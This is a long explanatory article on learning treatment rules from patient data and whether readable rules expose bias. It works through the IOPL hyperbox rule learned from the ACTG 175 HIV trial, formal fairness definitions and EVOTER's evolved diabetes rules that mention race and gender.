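# Reading learned treatment rules to find bias: what inspection shows and what it misses

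## How treatment rules are learned from patient data, and what averages hide

A treatment rule is a function that takes a patient's characteristics, such as age, weight and blood results, and returns a treatment. Statisticians and computer scientists also call it a policy or, when it covers a series of decisions over the course of an illness, a dynamic treatment regime. Hospital guidelines have always included such rules. In the early 2000s, Susan Murphy and James Robins pioneered methods that search patient data for the rule with the best results.

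Some of these methods return a long formula or a neural network. Others return a readable rule, such as a short if-then list or a small tree, in which a person can follow every decision. Researchers who build readable rules often present readability as a protection against discrimination. Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, write that with their rules "biases can be detected and ruled out", since a clinician would quickly notice if only men received a certain drug. They are right in the simplest case, but how far the claim extends depends on how the rule was learned from the data and how "bias" is defined.

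### The value of a rule

Write X for a patient's characteristics, π for a rule, and Y(a) for the outcome the patient would have under treatment a. The policy value of the rule is

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))],

the average outcome if doctors treated everyone as the rule prescribes. A learning method compares the values of many candidate rules and keeps the best one: the highest where Y measures health, the lowest where Y is death or cost. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, accordingly define the optimal regime as the one with the greatest benefit on average if the whole population followed it. Nothing in that definition refers to who receives the benefit.

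Computing V would be simple arithmetic if each patient's record contained the outcome under every treatment, but it contains only the outcome under the treatment the patient received. If a woman took the drug and recovered, nobody can observe what would have happened to her without it. Vollenweider, Schürch and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Personalized Treatment Decisions in Precision Medicine*, call this the fundamental problem of counterfactual inference. Randomised trials get round it by assigning treatments at random, so that the groups are alike on average in everything except the treatment. But trials are expensive, some would be unethical, and their participants may not resemble the patients a hospital sees. Much of the work on treatment rules therefore starts from ordinary medical records, in which doctors had reasons for the treatments they chose.

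### Confounding and overlap

Those reasons cause confounding, the distortion that arises when whatever led doctors to choose a treatment also affects the outcome. For example, doctors might give a drug that has no effect to 20 of 100 mildly ill patients and 80 of 100 severely ill ones. If 10% of the mild patients and 50% of the severe ones die with or without the drug, then 42 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated. A method that relied on this raw comparison would produce a rule against a harmless drug.

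*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in the records of intensive care patients whose blood pressure had collapsed from infection and who were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard drug for raising it. Among patients who also got a second drug, vasopressin, 53.8% died in hospital, compared with 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. But the vasopressin patients had been sicker from the start, with a median drug dose more than twice as high when shock set in. After the researchers adjusted for 24 baseline characteristics, the gap shrank from almost 16 percentage points to 1.6, with a confidence interval from 7.8 points lower to 5.5 points higher. The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor with a fairly weak link to both the choice of vasopressin and death (a risk ratio of about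 1.24) would account for all of the remaining gap.

Adjustment relies on assumptions that the records cannot fully confirm. The recorded outcome must be the one that the same treatment would produce under the rule, a condition called consistency. The recorded characteristics must include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of receiving each treatment, a condition called overlap or positivity. If doctors always gave vasopressin to a certain kind of patient, no record shows how such patients fare without it.

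Overlap often fails in part. Zhang and colleagues dropped 620 of their 3,035 patients, about a fifth, because the estimated probability of at least one of the three treatment strategies they compared was below 1% or above 99%. The problem is worse in early cancer care, where most choices follow guidelines, and Vollenweider and colleagues note that overlap is basically never met when there are more measured features than patients. They add that poor overlap does not always spoil predictions, and that much depends on why doctors chose the treatments they did. Poor overlap matters for bias because when doctors rarely treated a group, the data contain little evidence about how treatment affects its members, who may have been treated unfairly in the past.

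### Three ways to estimate the value

The most direct way to estimate V is to fit an outcome model, which predicts Y from the patient's characteristics and the treatment, and average its predictions under the treatments that the rule prescribes. These predictions replace the outcomes nobody saw. If the model is wrong about some kind of patient, that error carries over into the estimate.

Reweighting does without an outcome model. It keeps only the patients whose actual treatment matches the rule and counts each of them in inverse proportion to how likely that treatment was:

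V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} · Yᵢ / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the treatment patient i received and p its probability given the patient's characteristics. In the example of the useless drug, to evaluate the rule "treat everyone" one would count each treated mild patient 1/0.2 = 5 times and each treated severe patient 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The 20 mild patients then stand for 100, the 80 severe ones also for 100, and the weighted deaths come to 10 + 50 = 60 out of 200, or 30%. The rule "treat no one" also comes out at 30%, which is the right answer. The weakness lies in the weights. When a rule departs far from what doctors did, few patients match it, those few carry enormous weights, and the estimate swings with each of them. For that reason Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, build their rules from the treatments doctors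 already choose most often.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. It starts with the outcome model's prediction and adds a reweighted correction for the model's errors on patients whose outcomes are known. Its advantage, according to *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025), is that it converges on the true value as the sample grows if either the outcome model or the model of treatment probabilities is correct. If both are wrong, it may not converge on the true value.

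An estimated value can still make a rule look better than it is. The OVISS study derived a rule for when to start vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients and reported lower mortality when doctors' decisions had matched the rule. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, notes that this benefit was larger than earlier evidence suggested. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which is consistent with no effect. The guide advises caution but says better timing might explain part of the difference.

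### What a readable rule looks like

Tschernutter and colleagues illustrate the if-then form with an invented drug. A patient gets it if any one of these lines applies:

- aged 60 or under, weighing 80 kg or less, with mild symptoms
- aged 40 or under, weighing 80 kg or less, with severe symptoms
- aged 30 or under, weighing 100 kg or less, with severe symptoms

Everyone else goes without the drug. The same rule could be written as a tree that branches first on whether symptoms are mild or severe, then on age and weight. A points score would instead add up points for youth, low weight and mild symptoms, and patients above a threshold would get the drug. A very light patient of 62 might then qualify, whereas the list excludes everyone over 60, whatever their weight. *An application of weighted support vector machines to individualized second-line therapy selection* (2026) uses an additive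 rule to choose between two second-line drugs for Parkinson's disease, and cites clinicians' ability to inspect the rule directly as a strength.

A reader can see from the list that nobody over 60 gets the drug, and can check that against its known side effects. The list does not show how many patients each line covers or how much they benefit.

The septic shock study provides a real example of such a tree. The first branch splits patients by whether their highest drug dose over the previous six hours was at most 0.16 micrograms per kilogram per minute. At or below that dose, patients aged 60 or under stay on norepinephrine alone and older patients also get epinephrine. Above it, patients with very low blood pressure get vasopressin and the rest get epinephrine. Reading the tree reveals a possible problem with the rule for older patients. Zhang and colleagues remark that giving them epinephrine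 is at odds with the drug's record of heart attacks and poor circulation to the limbs.

But the tree has other faults that can't be seen by reading it. Its estimated mortality was 27.9% on the data used to build it, but 37.9% on patients held out from the fitting. When the researchers refitted it on resampled data, even the most common first question came up only about 20% of the time. Giving epinephrine to everybody had an estimated mortality of 37.0%, so the tree was no improvement on that simpler rule. (The paper's discussion describes treating everybody as worse than the doctors' own practice, at 47.3%, but these are death rates, so treating everybody did better.) Zhang and colleagues do not recommend the tree for use at the bedside, and call it a summary of where treatment effects seem to differ.

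### A rule that treats only men

Suppose 1,000 patients, 800 men and 200 women, share a condition, and a drug adds 10 units of health to anyone who takes it. Treating everyone gives a policy value, or average gain per patient, of 10. Under the rule "treat if male", the men gain 10 units each and the women gain nothing, so the value is 8,000 / 1,000 = 8, or 80% of the maximum.

Researchers who test their methods on simulated patients, for whom the best treatment is known, often report a second figure, the rule's accuracy. *Dimension-reduced outcome-weighted learning for estimating individualized treatment regimes in observational studies* (2026) measures accuracy as the share of patients for whom the rule picks the best treatment. The men-only rule scores 80% on this measure too. A rule that left out 200 patients chosen by lottery would get the same two figures, so the figures alone can't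 distinguish the two rules.

The reason is that the overall value is an average of the group values, weighted by the size of each group:

V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The smaller the group, the less its losses count. With 950 men and 50 women, the men-only rule would reach 9.5 out of 10.

A method that maximises V would not normally produce this rule, because treating everyone gives a higher V. It could produce it if the clinic had only 800 doses, since every way of using all 800 would then give the same V. It could also produce it if doctors had hardly ever given the drug to women, leaving too few records to estimate how much women gain.

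Reading the rule can reveal what the averages hide. Without any statistics, a clinician who sees "treat if male" can question why it excludes women. Judging whether the exclusion is justified takes some medical knowledge, because the same rule would be unobjectionable for a prostate drug.

### Three things "bias" can mean

The men-only rule is an easy case because it explicitly depends on sex. That is the plainest sense in which people call a rule biased, but it does not by itself show that anyone is worse off. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, imagine a job centre where women benefit more from vocational training and men from computer courses. Maximising average employment sends all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses. Each group gets what works best for it, but a centre that wants equal access to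 both programmes may still object.

A rule can also produce a difference between the sexes through a proxy, a variable that differs enough between groups to stand in for sex or race. Suppose, for example, that 400 of the 800 men and 160 of the 200 women in the clinic above weigh 80 kg or less, and that the rule is "treat if 80 kg or under". Men then gain 5 units on average and women 8. The rule does not mention sex, and it would cause no gap in a clinic where men and women weighed the same. Both Bearth and colleagues and Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, warn that deleting the sensitive variable does not solve this, because the remaining variables can carry the same information.

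Finally, a rule can benefit one sex less. Change the example so that the drug adds 10 units for men and only 2 for women, while a second drug, which nobody considered, would add 10 for women. "Treat everyone with the first drug" is as even-handed as a rule can be. It has a value of 8.4, and it leaves women with a fifth of what men get. (Statisticians also use "bias" for an estimate that confounding has pushed off target. Frauen and colleagues keep that sense apart from discrimination against a group, though confounded data can lead to both.)

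Two formal standards correspond to these complaints. Action fairness, as Frauen and colleagues define it, requires the prescribed treatment to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so a rule can violate it without mentioning sex. Value fairness requires that groups benefit comparably from the rule. The 80 kg rule fails action fairness because it treats half the men and four-fifths of the women, even though a man and a woman of the same weight always get the same decision.

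The standards can also conflict. Frauen and colleagues give an example with student loans in which 80% of applicants are men and half of each sex have high grades. A loan raises later salary only for men with high grades; everyone else does better without one. The best rule on average lends only to men with high grades. It violates action fairness, but all four groups have the same outcome, a gain of 1. The best rule that satisfies action fairness also lends to women with high grades. Their gain of 1 becomes a loss of 1, so the average for all women falls from 1 to 0, while the men stay at 1. In a larger simulation by the same researchers, requiring action fairness cut one group's value from 0.74 to 0.01 and left the other's at 1.46.

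A reader would immediately flag the first of those loan rules as unfair, but would be mistaken by the standard of value fairness. The reader could make the opposite mistake with "treat everyone" and "treat if 80 kg or under", because nothing in the text looks alarming and the difference lies in the patients. When a clinician or an auditor reads a real treatment rule, which of these can they detect: that the rule names sex, that it works through a proxy, or that it benefits one sex less?

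## An HIV treatment rule that never mentions sex

Tschernutter and colleagues make their claim about bias in one sentence of an appendix. Their paper also prints a complete rule learned from an HIV trial, so a reader can test the claim on their own example. The researchers go through criteria from a 2021 tutorial on explaining machine learning and name three uses of a readable rule: debugging the model, detecting biases and deciding when to trust it. Their only example of a bias is the men-only drug. Detecting a bias is different from ruling one out, because a reader can detect a bias by seeing it in the rule but can rule one out only if any bias would be visible there.

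### A rule made of boxes

Their method, IOPL (interpretable off-policy learning), describes the patients who should get a treatment by drawing boxes around them. If age and weight were the only characteristics, every patient would be a point on a chart and a box would be a rectangle, such as ages 20 to 60 and weights 50 to 80 kg. With twelve characteristics, the rectangle becomes a hyperbox, which has one interval for each characteristic. A patient inside at least one of the chosen boxes gets the treatment, and everyone else gets the alternative. The user sets the maximum number of boxes, M, and each box becomes one line of the printed rule.

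Yes-or-no characteristics work the same way. The HIV data code women as 0 and men as 1. A box that contains only men runs from 1 to 1, and its line would include the condition "male". A box that contains both sexes runs from 0 to 1, which excludes nobody, so its line leaves sex out.

To place the boxes, the method compares each candidate rule with the treatments that patients in the data received. It looks for the rule that minimises

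(1/n) Σ ψᵢ · 1{Tᵢ ≠ π(Xᵢ)},

where Tᵢ is the treatment patient i received and ψᵢ is the estimated cost of choosing the other one instead. Tschernutter and colleagues prove that the rule with the lowest total also has the best policy value.

Suppose the outcome model predicts that a patient would gain 50 immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood on two drugs and 20 on one. If she received two drugs, a rule that gives her one has a predicted loss of 30. If she received one, a rule that gives her two has a predicted loss of −30, which is a gain. The doubly robust version, which did best in the researchers' simulations, also corrects the loss using her actual outcome. If she had a one-half chance of receiving two drugs, received them and gained 60 cells, 10 more than predicted, the correction is 10 / 0.5 = 20 and the loss from giving her one drug rises to 50.

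The sum is an average over all patients, so the women in a mostly male trial have little effect on where the boxes go. A small group that no box covers gets the alternative treatment by default.

Infinitely many boxes are possible, but most are redundant. The smallest boxes around each subset of patients are enough to build the best rule, and their edges coincide with real patients' measurements. For 1,056 patients, there could still be 2¹⁰⁵⁶ such boxes, a number with 318 digits.

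The researchers write the choice among boxes as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable sⱼ equals 1 if box j belongs to the rule and 0 if it does not, and ξᵢ equals 1 if the rule disagrees with the treatment patient i received. The program minimises (1/n) Σ ψᵢξᵢ subject to Σ sⱼ ≤ M. Further constraints tie the two sets of variables together. For a patient who received the treatment and has a positive cost, one of them is

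ξᵢ + Σ sⱼ ≥ 1,

where the sum runs over the boxes that contain the patient. Either a chosen box covers the patient, or the disagreement counts towards the total.

There are too many possible boxes for any computer to list, so the algorithm uses column generation, which starts with a few boxes and adds others as needed. It first solves an easier problem in which a rule may include a fraction of a box. The solution gives each constraint a weight, and the algorithm uses these weights to work out which patients a new box should cover and which it should leave out. A second program then looks for the box that best balances these two aims. If that box would lower the total, the algorithm adds it and solves the easier problem again. Once no new box would help, if the solution still contains fractions of boxes, the algorithm takes the largest such box and splits the problem into one version with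 the box in the rule and one without it. It drops any version that can't beat the best complete rule so far.

The search finds the best rule for the data if it runs to the end. The researchers capped it at 50 rounds, so the rules they report may not be the best. Finding a new box is also slow, and they limit the method to about 1,000 patients and fewer than 15 characteristics, which they regard as typical of clinical data. Someone therefore has to choose the characteristics before the search begins.

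They also prove that enough boxes, fitted to enough data, can approximate practically any rule as closely as one likes. This helps accuracy, but it also lets the boxes approximate unfair rules, so the box format by itself protects only against unfairness that readers notice.

### The trial and the printed rule

The data come from AIDS Clinical Trials Group Study 175 (ACTG 175). *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (2026) reports that the trial began in December 1991 and enrolled 2,467 people with HIV. At screening they had between 200 and 500 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood. Doctors track HIV by counting these immune cells, and a normal count is 500 to 1,500. The trial randomly assigned each person to one of four regimens, so confounding is not a concern here. Tschernutter and colleagues used the 1,056 patients in the public data who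 received either zidovudine plus zalcitabine or zidovudine alone.

The outcome was the rise in a patient's CD4 count after 20 weeks. The algorithm could use twelve characteristics. Five were measurements: age, weight, counts of CD4 and CD8 cells (two types of immune cell), and the Karnofsky score, which rates from 0 to 100 how well a patient copes with daily life. The other seven were yes-or-no items: sex, race, homosexual activity, a history of injecting drugs, symptoms, earlier HIV treatment and haemophilia.

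The choice between these two treatments is now of historical interest. A year after the trial's main report appeared, its first author wrote that the most notable results came from three-drug combinations (Hammer, 1997). *Learning Robust Treatment Rules for Censored Data* (2024) says that modern therapy has since made HIV a chronic condition. The rule is still a useful example because it is complete and its data are public.

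With M set to 5, the method returned the rule below. A patient who meets every condition in any one row gets both drugs.

| Line | Age | Weight (kg) | CD4 | Karnofsky | CD8 | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13–62 | 47.8–87.09 | 122–411 | 90–100 | 116–2130 | – |
| B | 25–54 | 49.44–111.13 | 437–771 | 80–100 | 1059–2739 | no drug abuse, no haemophilia |
| C | 23–40 | 52.39–83.0 | 450–630 | 90–100 | 370–978 | – |
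| D | 17–43 | 92.7–149.0 | 143–770 | 80–100 | 418–3190 | – |
| E | 31–66 | 81.8–89.81 | 415–663 | 90–100 | 752–2248 | no drug abuse |
| Else | | | | | | zidovudine alone |

### Reading the five lines for bias

No line mentions sex, race or homosexual activity, although the algorithm could have used all three. Because the boxes fit tightly around real patients, leaving out sex means that every line covers at least one woman and one man in the trial. If only men had qualified for both drugs, all five lines would have included the word "male", and a reader would have caught the bias that Tschernutter and colleagues describe. But a line would omit the word even if it covered a hundred men and only one woman.

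Weight, however, appears in every line. The lowest limit is 47.8 kg, so patients lighter than that get zidovudine alone whatever their other results. Line D covers only patients who weigh 92.7 kg or more, but apart from an age limit of 43, its other conditions are loose. It accepts almost any CD4 count in the trial and a Karnofsky score as low as 80, and it has no condition about drugs or haemophilia. Since women weigh less than men on average, a reader looking for proxies for sex would question both weight limits.

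Haemophilia is a closer proxy for sex than weight is. It is an inherited bleeding disorder that occurs almost only in men, so the condition in line B excludes hardly any women. A 30-year-old man of 70 kg with a CD4 count of 500, a CD8 count of 1,200, a perfect Karnofsky score and no history of drug abuse gets both drugs under line B. If he had haemophilia, he would get zidovudine alone, because no other line fits him. This proxy therefore works against men, unlike the 47.8 kg limit, which probably works against women.

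A reader can see some of the rule's oddities only by combining lines. Consider a 30-year-old with a CD4 count of 350, a CD8 count of 800 and a Karnofsky score of 100. At 85 kg this patient gets both drugs under line A, and at 95 kg under line D, but at 90 kg the patient gets zidovudine alone. A medical reason for this gap is hard to think of, and a clinician who noticed it would have good reason to distrust the rule. A reader who checked each line separately could easily miss it.

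The way the method draws its boxes may explain such gaps. 47.8 kg is the weight of the lightest trial patient in the box the algorithm drew for line A. It need not reflect any evidence that lighter people do worse on two drugs. If the data did contain such evidence, the limit is a finding. If the trial instead had too few very light patients to make a larger box worthwhile, the limit withholds a treatment from people the trial hardly studied. A clinician would want to treat these cases differently, but the text of the rule would look the same in both.

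Other work on the trial gives only weak support for choosing treatment by weight. *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) tested whether the treatment effect on a different outcome (AIDS, death or a halving of the CD4 count within two years) varied between patients. It found weak evidence that the effect varied with weight, and a broader test for variation was not significant (p = 0.285).

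The default matters because it was the weaker treatment for at least some of these patients. Treatment Action Group's *conclusions for actg 175*, a summary by an HIV research and advocacy organisation, reports that people who had never taken zidovudine did better if they started on a combination, or on a different drug, than on zidovudine alone. *Isotonic subgroup selection* (2023), which analyses the same two arms, adds that the trial's aims included finding out how earlier drug exposure changes the response. Yet none of the five lines uses a patient's treatment history. An HIV specialist might well ask why. (One possible answer is that the rule aims at CD4 counts after 20 weeks, and the advocacy group's summary concerns illness and death.)

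Patients who get the default are also the hardest to find in the rule's text. When a rule has too many boxes to print, Tschernutter and colleagues suggest showing a clinician only the box that led to a given patient's treatment. Patients under 47.8 kg are in no box, so their clinicians would see nothing. The method can also draw boxes around patients who should not get the treatment, and the researchers recommend trying both versions to see which is shorter. The version that describes the excluded patients would be worth having for a bias check even if it were longer.

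### Does the rule treat fewer women?

Women were a small minority in the trial. The trial team's paper, *Differences between women and men in adverse events and CD4+ responses* (2000), reports 438 women and 2,029 men. The public data cover fewer patients, with 368 women among 2,139 according to *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (2020). Tschernutter and colleagues left out two arms, which included 179 women according to *Learning Robust Treatment Rules for Censored Data*. That leaves 189 women (18%) and 867 men in the data behind the printed rule.

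*Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) describes how AIDS studies commonly excluded women or included too few to give meaningful results, perhaps because of a stereotype that the disease mainly affected gay men.

Working out how the weight limits affect each sex would require separate weight data for men and women. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) gives an average for both sexes combined, which is 74.7 kg for the patients on zidovudine plus zalcitabine, with a standard deviation of 13.2 kg. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 2% of these patients would fall below 47.8 kg and about 9% above 92.7 kg.

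An invented example shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose the women averaged 65 kg and the men 77 kg, with standard deviations of 13 and 12.5 kg, which roughly reproduces the overall average and spread. Take patients with a CD4 count of 300 who meet all the other conditions of line A, and of line D too if they are young enough for it. Their treatment then depends only on weight and age:

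| Weight | Share of women | Share of men | Aged 17–43 | Aged 44–62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 47.8 kg | 9% | 1% | one drug | one drug |
| 47.8 to 87.09 kg | 86% | 78% | both drugs | both drugs |
| between 87.09 and 92.7 kg | 3% | 11% | one drug | one drug |
| 92.7 kg or more | 2% | 10% | both drugs | one drug |

Among the younger patients, 88% of each sex get both drugs. Among the older ones, 86% of the women do, but only 78% of the men. The 47.8 kg limit puts women at a disadvantage among the lightest patients, but the rule does not do so across the whole group. With other weights, the result could reverse. The actual result also depends on how CD4 and CD8 counts, age, Karnofsky scores, drug histories and haemophilia differed between the sexes, and on how these factors combine in individual patients.

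A reader can be certain that the rule never gives both drugs to patients who weigh less than 47.8 kg, are older than 66, or have a Karnofsky score under 80. A reader can also reasonably expect most of the very light patients to be women and most of the very heavy ones to be men. But a reader can't work out from the text what share of each sex gets both drugs, or even which sex gets them more often.

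Knowing those shares would settle action fairness but not value fairness. The trial team's analysis suggests that women and men may have responded differently to the default treatment. Among patients on zidovudine alone who had not taken HIV drugs before, men were four times as likely as women to reach one of the trial's endpoints. If women did better on the single drug, giving it to more of them might be medically justified. The team treats this difference only as a suggestion. Women also entered the trial with about half as much virus in their blood as men, among the patients whose virus levels were measured.

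The same paper reports that women cut back on or stopped taking another of the trial's drugs, didanosine, more often than men, and that differences in weight did not fully explain why. If sex affects treatment in ways that weight does not capture, a rule that uses weight in place of sex can serve women badly because it leaves sex out.

### The missing check

Anyone with the public data could count how many women and men the rule assigns to each treatment. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AIDS Clinical Trials Group Study 175* (2023) provides the records of all 2,139 patients and flags sex and race as sensitive. R Documentation's *AIDS Clinical Trials Group Study 175* describes a copy of the data that includes every variable in the five lines, along with sex and the treatment each patient received. Applying the rule to the 1,056 patients would show what share of women and what share of men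 qualify for both drugs. This check takes a few lines of code, but the paper by Tschernutter and colleagues does not include it.

A second step would be to estimate the policy value for each sex by the reweighting described earlier. The paper gives overall values for the HIV rules, where lower is better. The five-box rule scores −0.0540, the best tree −0.0349 and a linear points score −0.0021. The method minimises this same quantity, and the researchers give the values only for completeness. Separate estimates for each sex would be less precise. Only about half of the 189 women would have received the treatment the rule prescribes, so the estimate for women would rest on about 95 people.

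*Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* shows that such a calculation is feasible on this trial. The researchers suspected that rules learned from so few women might not suit women, and they tested this on the arms that received zidovudine plus zalcitabine or didanosine alone. On average, the combination did worse than didanosine by 9.0 CD4 cells in men and by 1.4 in women. They then learned rules from a mixed sample and scored them on women only. Women gained an average of 10.6 cells under the standard rule and 13.9 under the best setting of a rule designed to hold up when the mix of patients changes. The 13.9 overstates the gain, because the researchers chose that setting using the results on the test women. When they chose it using a separate group of 50 women, the gain was 11.8 or 11.2, depending on the method. Each test also used only 22 women, although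 the researchers repeated the procedure 1,500 times with different samples. The evidence that the standard rule does worse for women is therefore weak, but it does address women's outcomes, which can't be learned from reading the rule.

Even a good result for the trial's women might not carry over to other women. The same paper cites a 2005 finding that the entry criteria of many AIDS Clinical Trials Group trials would have excluded 28% to 68% of the HIV-positive women in a large American cohort, the Women's Interagency HIV Study. *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* compares that cohort with the women in ACTG 175 and finds that the benefit of the other three regimens over zidovudine alone appears to differ between the two groups (p = 0.04), although hidden confounding in the cohort could also produce this result. A hospital that adopted such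 a rule would need to repeat the count on its own patients, whose weights and blood counts might be quite different.

### What the ten practitioners rated

The evidence that clinicians can read the rule comes from a five-minute questionnaire, which Tschernutter and colleagues emailed to practitioners in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden. They report ten replies, from seven doctors, a radiology specialist and two pharmacists. The questionnaire presented three rules for the HIV data: the five-box rule, a linear points score and a decision tree. The practitioners rated how interpretable they found each rule's logic, from 0 ("black box") to 10 ("fully transparent"), with 5 as neutral.

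| Form of rule | The ten ratings, in the same order of practitioners | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7, 7, 9, 4, 7, 7, 7, 6, 7, 9 | 7.0 |
| Points score | 3, 4, 5, 8, 5, 7, 3, 4, 9, 8 | 5.6 |
| Decision tree | 8, 9, 7, 7, 8, 9, 8, 9, 8, 9 | 8.2 |

Nine of the ten practitioners rated the boxes above neutral, and nine said they would consider using recommendations in that form. The two groups differed because the doctor who gave the boxes a 4 would consider using them, while another who gave them a 6 would not. Tschernutter and colleagues describe the boxes as largely on par with the alternatives, with a slight preference for trees. That slightly overstates how well the boxes did, since eight practitioners rated the tree higher and only one rated it lower.

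The ratings may also reflect content as much as form, because the practitioners saw three different rules, learned by different algorithms, rather than one rule written in three ways. Written as a tree, the five-box rule could need up to 120 questions in a row (two limits for each of twelve characteristics, for each of five boxes), and probably no one would have rated that an 8. The questionnaire's wording may also have helped the boxes, since it described them as "our 'new' artificial intelligence" and the other two as coming without guarantees of accuracy.

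For the claim about bias, the survey's larger problem is that none of its four questions concerns gender or fairness. Yet the paper's introduction criticizes black boxes because nobody can tell whether age or gender affected a decision. Practitioners didn't have to work out a patient's treatment, find a mistake or say which patients lose out. A practitioner could follow every line, give the rule a 9 and never notice what happens to the patient of 90 kg. Asking which patients can never get both drugs would have been a start. The survey measured whether people feel they understand a rule, and other researchers have tested whether such readers spot its faults. Feuerriegel later co-wrote the paper by Frauen and colleagues, which builds fairness into a rule's training so that less depends on the reader.

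## A diabetes rule set that names race and gender

The five-line HIV rule leaves out sex and race, so anyone searching it for bias has to reason about weight and haemophilia. A rule set for hospital patients with diabetes looks easier to check because it contains the words "gender", "Asian", "African American" and "Hispanic". In *EVOTER*, Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) print it next to an expert's plain-English translation, so a reader can compare the two line by line. They argue that such rules make biases explicit and let experts edit them out, which would be very difficult with other kinds of machine learning.

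### How EVOTER evolves rules

EVOTER learns if-then rules by artificial evolution. Each condition multiplies a feature by a number and compares the result with a fixed value or with another feature, also multiplied by a number. *Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2025) sets out a grammar in which a condition can also square or cube a feature, or use its value from up to nine time steps earlier. Each rule has one or more conditions that lead to an action, and a default action applies when no rule fits.

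Comparing two features works well for measured quantities. In one test, EVOTER kept a pole upright on a moving cart with a single rule and a default. It pushed left if 0.11 × velocity³ < 0.87 × angle, and otherwise pushed right. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so even a tree with four levels only approximates this boundary.

The search starts with a population of random rule sets and scores each one. High-scoring sets become parents. Crossover combines parts of two parents, for instance the first few rules of one and the remaining rules of the other. Mutation makes random changes, such as altering a number, swapping a feature or deleting a condition. The process then repeats with the new generation.

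*EVOTER* describes redundant conditions as common in evolved rule sets, probably because they make a rule set less likely to break when part of it changes at random. A condition that has no effect doesn't lower the score, so there is little selection pressure to remove it.

In a game, the score comes from playing. For patients, EVOTER uses a surrogate model, which predicts outcomes and takes the place of real patients when the search scores a rule set. The researchers first train a predictor f̂(x, a) on records of patients, treatments and outcomes. Evolution then looks for the rule set π that maximises

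E[f̂(x, π(x))],

the average predicted outcome. This amounts to estimating the policy value with an outcome model alone. The best version of the HIV method also corrected its predictions with patients' real outcomes, and EVOTER has no such correction. The predictor in the diabetes experiment is a neural network, so the readable rules owe their scores to a model that nobody can read.

### The hospital records and the two goals

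The records come from 130 US hospitals and hospital networks and cover 1999 to 2008. Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014) extracted 101,766 admissions for *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, each lasting one to 14 days and including a diagnosis of diabetes. EVOTER could use more than 50 features of the patient and the hospital stay, including race, gender and age, and could choose among 21 treatments.

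The experiment had two goals, fewer readmissions and better discharge outcomes. A patient who was never readmitted scored 1 point, one readmitted within 30 days scored 0, and one readmitted later scored −1. Going home scored 2 points, dying scored −4, and other outcomes, such as a transfer to another hospital, scored −1.

The readmission points, as printed, are odd because they make a late return worse than an early one. Strack and colleagues, by contrast, counted only returns within 30 days as readmissions, a cut-off that funding agencies often use. Deaths are also a problem, because a patient who dies in hospital can't be readmitted and so presumably counts as a success on the first goal. Strack and colleagues removed deaths and hospice discharges from their analysis to avoid bias. A reader of the finished rules would see neither problem, because the rules list only conditions and drugs.

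The researchers trained the predictor on about 66,000 samples, validated it on about 33,000 and tested it on about 33,000. These add up to more than the 101,766 admissions in the data, so some of the groups must overlap. The predictor classified about 80% of the test cases correctly. The researchers then evolved 100 rule sets for 40 generations. Sending patients home early can bring them back sooner, so the two goals conflict, and the process produced a range of rule sets with different trade-offs.

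The paper prints the best of these rule sets. For this set, the predictor estimated that 99% of patients would be sent home and 99% would not be readmitted. In the records, the figures were 78% and 60%.

### Conditions on yes-or-no features

As the paper notes, the features in these rules take only the values 0 and 1. A patient is Asian or not, and even age consists of yes-or-no questions about ten-year bands. One of the conditions for insulin is

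0.18 × gender ≥ 0.38 × Asian.

With two yes-or-no features there are only four cases to check:

| Gender | Asian | Left side | Right side | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 | no |

Asian patients fail the condition and everyone else meets it, so "gender" has no effect. That would still be true if the data coded the sexes as 1 and 2, because 0.18 × 2 is 0.36, just under 0.38.

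By the same reasoning, any condition of the form a·x ≥ b·y with b larger than a holds exactly when y is 0, whatever x is. Seven of the 13 conditions in the rule set have this form. One of them is 0.12 × African American ≥ 0.15 × Court/Law, which excludes patients sent by a court or the police and does not depend on whether a patient is African American.

The last condition for insulin works differently:

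0.03 × Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × Emergency Room.

| Hispanic | Emergency room | Left side | Right side | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.76 | yes |

Only Hispanic patients who did not come through the emergency room fail this condition. Any positive multiplier on Hispanic ethnicity up to 0.76 would exclude the same patients, so the small value of 0.03 does not mean that ethnicity is almost irrelevant, as it would in a points score.

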